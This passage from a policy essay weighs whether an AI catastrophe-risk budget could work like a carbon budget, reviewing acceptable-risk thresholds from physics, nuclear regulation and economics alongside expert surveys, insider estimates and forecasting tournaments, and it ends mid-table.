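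UNEP responded by changing the benchmark. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reposts the agency's summary, describes a new scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The peak has a 66% chance of staying within or below that range, and the return has about a 50% chance. If countries fully implement their pledges, the gap between their emissions and this scenario will be 16 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2035. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the previous year's scenario, which assumed that countries had started cutting emissions in 2020. The new benchmark is more realistic, but the 9 billion tonne reduction in the gap comes from changing the scenario rather than from cutting emissions.

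The world is in effect planning to exceed its carbon budget and remove the excess CO2 later. Reversing 0.1°C of warming would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of CO2, roughly five years of current emissions. Forster and colleagues warn that removal may cool the planet less effectively after a large overshoot. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal methods, which exclude planting trees, currently remove less CO2 in a year than fossil fuels emit in half an hour.

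An overshoot of an AI risk budget could not be reversed at any price. If the world ran a 1.5% risk under a 1% limit and survived, the cumulative total would stay over the limit even if future risk fell to zero. The parties would then have to stop AI development permanently, ignore the limit, or set a new one, and the climate record suggests they would set a new one.

### Which conditions AI would share

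Governments have accepted revisions to the carbon budget for more than a decade, partly because no treaty gives states legal allowances based on the IPCC's figures. No permits lost value when the budget was revised upward in 2018, and the later cuts did not force power stations to close. Scientists could also revise the budget without weakening the case for having one, because the direction of the trend, the measurement of emissions and the structure of the equation stayed the same.

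It was never in doubt that every tonne of CO2 adds to warming, and holding the temperature at any level requires net emissions to fall to about zero. Governments should therefore cut emissions whether the budget for 1.5°C is 100 billion or 500 billion tonnes. Experts on AI disagree about whether some contributions raise or lower the risk, as well as by how much. A new model might help attackers write malware and also help defenders find the flaws first, and a laboratory may argue that its most advanced system makes everyone safer by speeding up safety research. A revised estimate could therefore make a project that was counted as using up the budget seem to add to it.

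Emissions are the part of the carbon budget that scientists measure best, but Forster and colleagues still put the uncertainty at 8% for fossil CO2 and 70% for CO2 from land use. In this year's edition, the Global Carbon Project also raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought, as Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains. Self-reporting causes larger discrepancies. Governments' inventories for 2023 add up to 10.6 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent less than the scientists' total, mainly because governments take credit for the extra CO2 absorbed by forests on managed land that grow faster in CO2-rich air.

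The closest equivalent to emissions in AI is the computing power that developers use to train and run their models, which inspectors could measure, at least in large data centers. But AI has no counterpart to K, the warming per tonne. A tonne of CO2 does about the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers control them. Better algorithms also make the same amount of computation produce more capable models each year, so any conversion from computing power to risk would soon be out of date.

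The equation's structure is the easiest of the three to imitate. States could agree on a formula for AI risk, as COSPAR did for Mars, and publish the value of every term. The results would still be less stable than carbon budgets, because a formula like the Mars one multiplies all its terms. The carbon equation mostly adds and subtracts its terms, and the upper end of the likely range for K, the only divisor, is less than two and a half times the lower end.

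An agreed formula would at least let reviewers separate changes in risk from changes in how it is estimated. At each review, they could apply last year's method to this year's systems before applying the new one. Suppose ten systems each had an estimated risk of 0.002% a year, for a total of 0.02%. A year later there are twelve systems, and a new method puts each at 0.005%, for a total of 0.06%. The old method would have given a total of 0.024%, so the new systems account for 0.004 percentage points of the increase and the change of method for the other 0.036. Developers could fairly be asked to answer for the first amount. The parties would need a rule for who gives up part of their share because of the second, and they would have to agree on it before anyone knew which way the estimate would move.

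## How low the limit should be

The acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe, like that of exceeding 1.5°C of global warming, has to be chosen because it can't be measured. Published figures for the acceptable chance of human extinction range from 1 in 10 billion trillion a year to 97% for a single decision. Some authors base their figures on the limits people accept for other dangers, and others calculate them from gains and losses in welfare. The parties to a budget could also ask the public what chance it would accept.

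### Limits carried over from other dangers

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, had told her he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance had been more than about 3 in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* also reports a denial by Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division and said that ignition was impossible. Compton never disputed Buck's version, so he probably did name the figure, but the evidence is Buck's memory of a conversation.

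Compton feared that Germany would build the bomb first, so his limit already took into account the very large benefit of preventing that. Even so, he told Buck that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. With 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of 3 in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

Physicists had a similar argument in 1999 about a particle collider on Long Island. One group calculated that the chance it would create particles that would destroy the Earth was at most 1 in 50 million, and called this bound safe. Adrian Kent, another physicist, objected that a risk of that size meant 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He started instead from the limits for radiation hazards and scaled them to the whole population. AI Impacts reports that this gave him a limit of 1 in a quadrillion a year for people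 now alive, and 1 in 10 billion trillion if future generations count.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell derived a limit for AI from nuclear safety in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, an interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth. Russell argued that if people accept a 1-in-10-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, they should accept an extinction risk between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about 0.1% a year.

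Russell's nuclear premise is too strict. The American target for core damage, the usual meaning of a meltdown, is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times looser than his figure. His number matches a British design objective for a large release of radioactive material, a rarer and worse event. That objective also applies to one reactor, whereas his limit on extinction covers the world. Reducing the American target by the same factor of 10 to 100 would give an extinction limit of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year.

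Russell's second step, however, is lenient. HSE's short-lived limit for a whole program of British reactors allowed one accident killing up to 1,000 people every 10,000 years. Extinction would kill 8 million times as many people, so a limit with the same expected deaths would be 1 in 80 billion a year. But HSE also tolerates a risk to any one person of up to 1 in 10,000 a year. Because extinction would kill everyone, that rule would allow a probability of extinction of up to 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE's rules therefore support limits that differ by a factor of 8 million, depending on whether the limit is based on total deaths or on each person's risk.

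Most of these limits also ignore what people would gain by taking the risk. Someone who accepts a 1 in a million risk for a collider might accept a higher one for a cure for cancer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he might accept a risk as high as 2% if AI could answer humanity's greatest questions.

### How a planner trades growth against extinction

Economists include the gains by imagining a planner who wants people's lives to go as well as possible. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives this planner a single choice. AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but with some probability it would kill everyone at the start. The largest acceptable probability is

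limit = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

The result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. Above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. With a coefficient of 2, and today's consumption counted as 1, the welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. A year is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. Jones then adds up all future years, weighting each less than the one before to reflect a 1% death rate and a 1% discount rate. The total is 325 without AI and about 342 with it, so the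 planner should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Infinite wealth on the first day would raise the total only to 350 and the limit to 7.1%.

Longer lives raise the limit much more than money does, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

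Jones also considers a danger that continues for as long as people use the AI. Each year of use permanently raises consumption by 10% but carries some chance of ending the world. The planner should stop when that chance exceeds the growth rate divided by the value of a year of life. Today that limit is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. It tightens as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. With a coefficient of 2, it falls to 1% a year once consumption has risen by 57%.

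Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar calculation for an AI that takes over the economy. In their preferred case, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. The planner should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The two sets of results agree fairly well at low risk aversion and very badly at high risk aversion:

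| Coefficient of risk aversion | Jones (10% growth) | Growiec and Prettner (30% growth) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 45% |
| 1.5 | | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | |

Most of the gap comes from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. The figure looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would mean a person could survive on a dollar a year. At a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times annual consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Using Jones's value would raise the limit from 0.28% to about 16% in their preferred case, and from 0.001% to about 8% at a coefficient of 2. Negotiators should therefore not treat 0.28% as the standard economic answer.

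The assumed growth rate matters much less when welfare has a ceiling. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, increasing growth under AI from 5% to 40% raises the limit only from 0.11% to 0.30%. At a coefficient of 1, it raises the limit from 9% to 53%.

A lower discount rate can raise or lower the limit, depending on when the danger comes. If the danger comes at the start and the benefits come later, a more patient planner may accept more risk. At a coefficient of 1, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the limit from 34% to 88%. If AI brings wealth now and certain extinction later, patience makes the planner more cautious. In the preferred case, the planner would agree only if extinction were at least 196 years away, and a discount rate of 1% would extend this to 613 years. The danger can also affect the discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that the prospect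 of death or extinction is enough to make a planner discount the future, so people who expect a catastrophe may do less to prevent one.

These limits are the most risk a planner would accept, not a target. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how far society should reduce the risk if it builds the AI anyway. In the paper's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Even with no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety throughout the decade, which would cut the risk to about 0.67%.

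### Whether people alive today should accept more

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching the AI then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

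The 97% is a break-even point between launching now and never launching, and it depends on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give 33%. If people discounted future years at 3%, the formula would give 44% even with the full extension. In Bostrom's later models, the world can wait while researchers make AI safer. In many of them, the best plan is to develop AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

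Bostrom's models probably make waiting look worse than it is. They give everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people have decades left and could survive a short delay.

Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about them. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but it points to a real problem with the calculation, which assumes that people care mainly about the length and quality of their own lives. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A company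 that launched one would be choosing for 8 billion people, unlike a patient who chooses surgery and risks only one life.

On the forum LessWrong, a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would cite it as a reason to speed up. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the view behind the calculation overall, and that it might be one component of a more complex view. On that reading, the 97% is not a proposed limit, and negotiators should not use it as one.

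### Asking the public

A poll could ask people what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for stated benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proven safe. The poll question did not specify a probability or what people would lose by waiting, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI.

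Taken literally, "proven safe" means a limit of zero, but many people who say it may mean tested to a high standard. About three-quarters of the respondents also wanted regulation like that for medicines, with extensive testing before release, and regulators approve medicines that they know will harm some patients. Biologists also went ahead without proof of zero risk after pausing some genetic engineering experiments over fears of creating new diseases. They resumed most of the work in 1975 under strict guidelines, although Paul Berg, one of their leaders, later recalled that nobody could say the risk was zero.

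People's choices between money and safety give indirect evidence of how much risk they accept. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, a figure economists infer largely from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that rate, a person would want $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so a year in which AI raised it by 1% would compensate the average American for a risk of about 1 in 12,000, or 0.008%. A 1% limit over 75 years allows a similar risk, about 0.013% a year.

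However, these values come from small risks that people took individually and often by choice. Jones acknowledges that many people see a 10% chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each person's chance of dying is the same. Growiec and Prettner suggest this is because when one person dies, their children can live on, but extinction leaves nobody.

### Why the answers differ so much

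Much of the disagreement is about what the world loses by waiting. Suppose that safety research removes a fraction *r* of the remaining AI risk each year, and that each year of delay costs a fraction *h* of what successful AI would save. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it costs in other losses. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the two balance when *rp* = *h*(1 − *p*), so the launch should go ahead once the risk has fallen to

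p = h / (h + r)

This ignores discounting and assumes that successful AI would end the losses completely. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the limit depends on which losses count:

| What the world loses by waiting | Yearly loss | Highest acceptable risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, at Bostrom's assumed death rate | 2.5% | 20% |
| Lives, at the actual death rate | 0.8% | 7% |
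| Humanity's survival, with a high estimate of other dangers | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's survival, with a lower estimate of nuclear and biological dangers | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Humanity's survival, with natural dangers only | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

The last three rows describe someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival. To them, deaths during a delay matter little compared with the loss of all future generations, so the only strong reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first. The high estimate uses figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, cited by Growiec and Prettner, that put the chance of extinction from causes other than AI at roughly 7% by 2100. The two lower estimates follow Growiec and Prettner's own discussion of how long humanity would survive without AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also compares AI with other dangers and finds that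 a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but it warns that selfish actors who want to live longer would accept more risk.

Under this formula, the acceptable risk goes up if safety research slows down, because waiting then reduces the risk by less. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the limit at the actual death rate would be about 43% instead of 7%. A budget based on this calculation would reward developers for neglecting safety, so the parties should fix the limit in advance and not raise it when progress is slow.

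Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the limit. In Jones's model with infinite wealth, it lowers the limit from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't improve health. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because an enormous number of future people would also live longer. This result assumes that a world without advanced AI would never find another way to extend life, which seems unlikely over many generations.

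An average can also hide people who gain little. Growth is worth most to the poor, and medical progress to the old and the sick. A healthy 25-year-old with a comfortable income has more to lose and can wait longer. Someone who would receive neither money nor treatment should accept no added risk. If everyone had to agree, the limit would therefore be close to zero. Haggstrom recognises this and asks for a majority instead. Growiec and Prettner also think that the people who actually decide, political leaders and the heads of AI companies, have exceptionally little fear of such risks.

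### The cases for a near-zero and a higher limit

Supporters of a near-zero limit can point out that, unlike extinction, delay is reversible. A world that waits 30 years for safer AI loses many lives it might have saved, but it can still have the benefits afterward. In the meantime, it can use less dangerous AI for medicine and research, so the gain from taking the risk is smaller than a comparison with no AI suggests. If wealth has diminishing value, much faster growth adds little to lives that are already good. Supporters can also object that nobody has asked most of the people who would bear the risk whether they accept it.

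The case for a higher limit is that a near-zero limit would in practice be a ban with no end date, since no safety argument for a new kind of AI is reliable enough to support a figure like 1 in 100 million. Bostrom lists several dangers of a long ban, including secret programs, a surveillance state to enforce it, and a sudden jump in AI abilities when it ended, because computer chips would have kept improving. People would also keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and the world would remain exposed to war and engineered pandemics.

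These arguments support a limit that a careful developer might one day be able to meet, but not the highest figures in the literature. Limits of 35% or more depend on at least one doubtful assumption, for example that the value of extra wealth never falls quickly, that the world must choose between AI now and AI never, or that future generations don't count. A government that cared only about its living citizens could defend a limit of a few percent, and one that also cared about humanity's survival would have trouble defending more than 1%. The example used so far, 1% over 75 years, is therefore near the highest limit the second government could accept, and it is still thousands of times higher than the limits Compton and Russell proposed.

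## What expert surveys and public forecasts say

Most AI researchers and forecasters who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe put it above 1% for this century, and some people who build the most advanced systems put it above 10% for the next decade. By these estimates, the world would already be over a budget of 1% for 75 years on the day it began. But the estimates vary with how the question is worded and who is asked, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

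### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most cited figures come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in the fall of 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). The 2,778 researchers who took part, 15% of those contacted, had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Most of them answered one of three questions about extinction. The broadest was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A second version specified a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a time limit.

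| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because the second includes the first, but its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Adding a time limit made little difference. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the danger within a century, or they paid little attention to the period. If they paid little attention to it, their answers would be harder to use for a budget,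 which has to specify a period.

Other wordings produced larger gaps. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some rare events.

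The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers to the broadest question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. From the same answers, a treaty that used the mean would start from a risk up to about three times as high as one that used the median.

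Worried researchers may also have been more willing to respond. If the 85% who didn't take part had all answered zero, the mean estimate for the next 100 years would fall from 14.4% to about 2.2%, still above 1%, but the median would be zero.

Estimates of extinction risk barely changed in response to news about AI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%.

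### Later surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers that a University College London team ran in June and July 2024. The survey did not ask for probabilities. About 7.6% of the people invited started it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future.

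The 3% is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, since someone can worry more about a likely harm than an unlikely disaster. But a 5% chance that everyone dies means about 400 million expected deaths. Few people who took that number literally would name misinformation as their main worry, so many researchers may not take their own probabilities literally.

Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023, when 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, although the two surveys asked different questions.

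The most useful recent figures for a budget come from a panel that answered in May and June 2026, because they specify both an event and a period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
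| Slow: AI remains an assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a much smaller event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the same panel's median was 62% by 2050.

MIT FutureTech's experts were more pessimistic. According to MIT Sloan, they judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continued, and five of them stayed above 10% even with reasonable safeguards. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that required far fewer deaths than MIT FutureTech's threshold of a million. Experts who judge risks one at a time may not notice the combined probability their answers imply.

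In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American national security practitioners to estimate the risk of catastrophe and say what level of risk they considered acceptable. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level. The sample may lean toward people who worry about AI, because the respondents came through professional networks and the Future of Life Institute supported the work.

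The same practitioners gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the results, *AI and the Future of National Security*, specifies that this meant losing control with no way to regain it. But only 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050. Either many of them think humans could permanently lose control of AI without mass deaths, or they answered inconsistently. A budget that counted only deaths would leave out most of the danger they described.

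The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to learn them.

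### What insiders have said

A "p(doom)" is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists publicly stated estimates that range from less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also warns that people mean different things by "doom".

In September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* quotes him as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. He gave no time period.

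In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said the danger would come from superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Samuel Marks, a colleague, said extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes no probability from Marks.

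Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Reviewers could not compare that phrase with a limit on the probability of catastrophe because it gives no number.

Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Insiders have seen models that outsiders have not, which is a reason to take their estimates seriously but doesn't make them accurate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given an estimate of 10% to 20%, said that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

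### The gap between the estimates and the limits

If the annual risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years means 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. This is 78 times the limit of 0.013% a year (1% over 75 years) and about a million times a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, the less strict end of Russell's range. At 1.05% a year, the world would use the 1% meant for 75 years in less than one year, and a year's allowance under Russell's limit in 30 seconds.

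Other estimates also exceed both limits. The table includes one from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

| Estimate | Constant annual risk | Multiple of 0.013% | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 78 | 1,000,000 |
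| AI researchers in 2023, mean: 14.4% in 100 years | 0.16% | 12 | 160,000 |
| Expert panel, rapid progress: 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 11 | 140,000 |
| AI researchers in 2023, median: 5% in 100 years | 0.05% | 4 | 51,000 |
| Metaculus: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 3 | 41,000 |
| Expert panel, slow progress: 2% by 2100 | 0.03% | 2 | 27,000 |

If governments accepted any of these estimates, they would have no allowance to divide, and either limit would in effect ban the work that creates the risk. People who want a ban could propose one without estimating anything. Governments that didn't want one would need a limit that started near the present estimate and became stricter. If the annual risk started at 1.05% and halved every year, it would take between six and seven years to reach 0.013% and 20 years to reach 1 in 100 million. Even with such rapid progress on safety, the cumulative risk would be about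 2.1%, twice the 1% budget.

A constant annual risk doesn't match what Hubinger described, though. If present models added no risk and the whole 10% fell in the last three years of the decade, the world would comply with an annual limit for seven years and then exceed it by a factor of about 260. Under a cumulative limit, reviewers would see the problem from the start, but only if they counted the forecast risk of systems that nobody had built yet.

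### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability can't serve as a justification unless someone can explain where it came from.

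Extinction caused by AI has no reference class, which is a set of similar cases used to estimate risk, such as the driving records insurers use. Forecasters have tried substitutes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these reveal little about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no tested theory allows a similar calculation for AI.

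That leaves personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster could realistically build a record long enough for a government to trust. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts, scored by a common rule, to show that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one. They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

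The scoring problem is less severe if the test uses only rare events. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of a thousand events with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 expects about ten to happen and will probably see none. But a forecaster who does well on other rare events might not do well on AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

A common reply is that people who refuse to give a number still imply one. A government that would block any project with a risk above 1% acts as if the risk is lower when it allows a project. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a p(doom) of 15% was about a thousand times too high to be called techno-optimist, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%. They were commenting on the label rather than estimating the risk, but a 0.015% risk spread over 75 years would still be about 200 times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year.

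However, a government that allows a project implies at most that the risk is below some limit, and it may have other reasons for allowing the project, such as doubts that a ban would work. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm across a range of possible risks, including a negligible one. One reader replied that such policies should also work if the risk is high, and that people who consider the estimates unreliable can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. The objection is fair because Narayanan and Kapoor reject such restrictions and place the burden of proof on those who propose them. A probability budget would place that burden on developers.

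Another reader pointed out that forecasters who give a p(doom) usually don't say what they expect people to do about the danger. If a forecaster gives 2% because they expect strict regulation, a government can't use that figure to show that regulation is unnecessary. Forecasters would have to state which policies they assumed, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress.

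Grace and colleagues describe their own results as educated guesses that should be one piece of evidence among several. Surveys show the spread of informed opinion, and the 2023 answers show no consensus among AI researchers that the risk is negligible or that it is high. But a survey can't measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, and a larger sample doesn't correct a mistake that respondents share.

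Agreement can also be misleading. Kauk put AI Impacts' broadest question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably repeated what people had written, including published polls. Human experts read those polls too, so if their estimates converge, they may be copying one another rather than learning more about the risk.

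Most of these surveys also cover only the risk from AI as a whole. A regulator that accepted an estimate of 5% for the century would still not know whether a particular project contributed a tenth of that risk or a millionth, so it could not decide how much to deduct from the developer's share of the budget.

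## Experiments on whether forecasts converge and hold

A budget with periodic reviews would need a new estimate of the risk each time. One-off surveys can't show whether experts who disagree would come closer to agreement if they had time to argue, or whether the same people would give the same answer a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested both. In two experiments, people with opposing views argued for weeks or months and barely changed their minds. Asking the public the question in a different format changed their answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

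### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They worked in teams, wrote down reasons for their forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

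The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't simply pay for accurate forecasts about 2100, because nobody can check them until then. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it tested bonuses for people who gave persuasive reasons and also correctly predicted other participants' answers. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. Better forecasters may see less danger, but someone can also predict a group's opinions well and share its mistakes.

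Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median estimates for AI by 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies) | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

With a 1% limit on the probability of extinction over roughly the same period, the specialists' estimate is three times the limit and the superforecasters' estimate is less than half of it.

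Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. As support, the researchers found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

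Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations. They had argued in slow comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the original reasoning by the time it came. Other readers noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, so they may not have been representative of their fields.

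### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much closer contact. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

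Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their estimates for 2100 hardly changed:

| Camp | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
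| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

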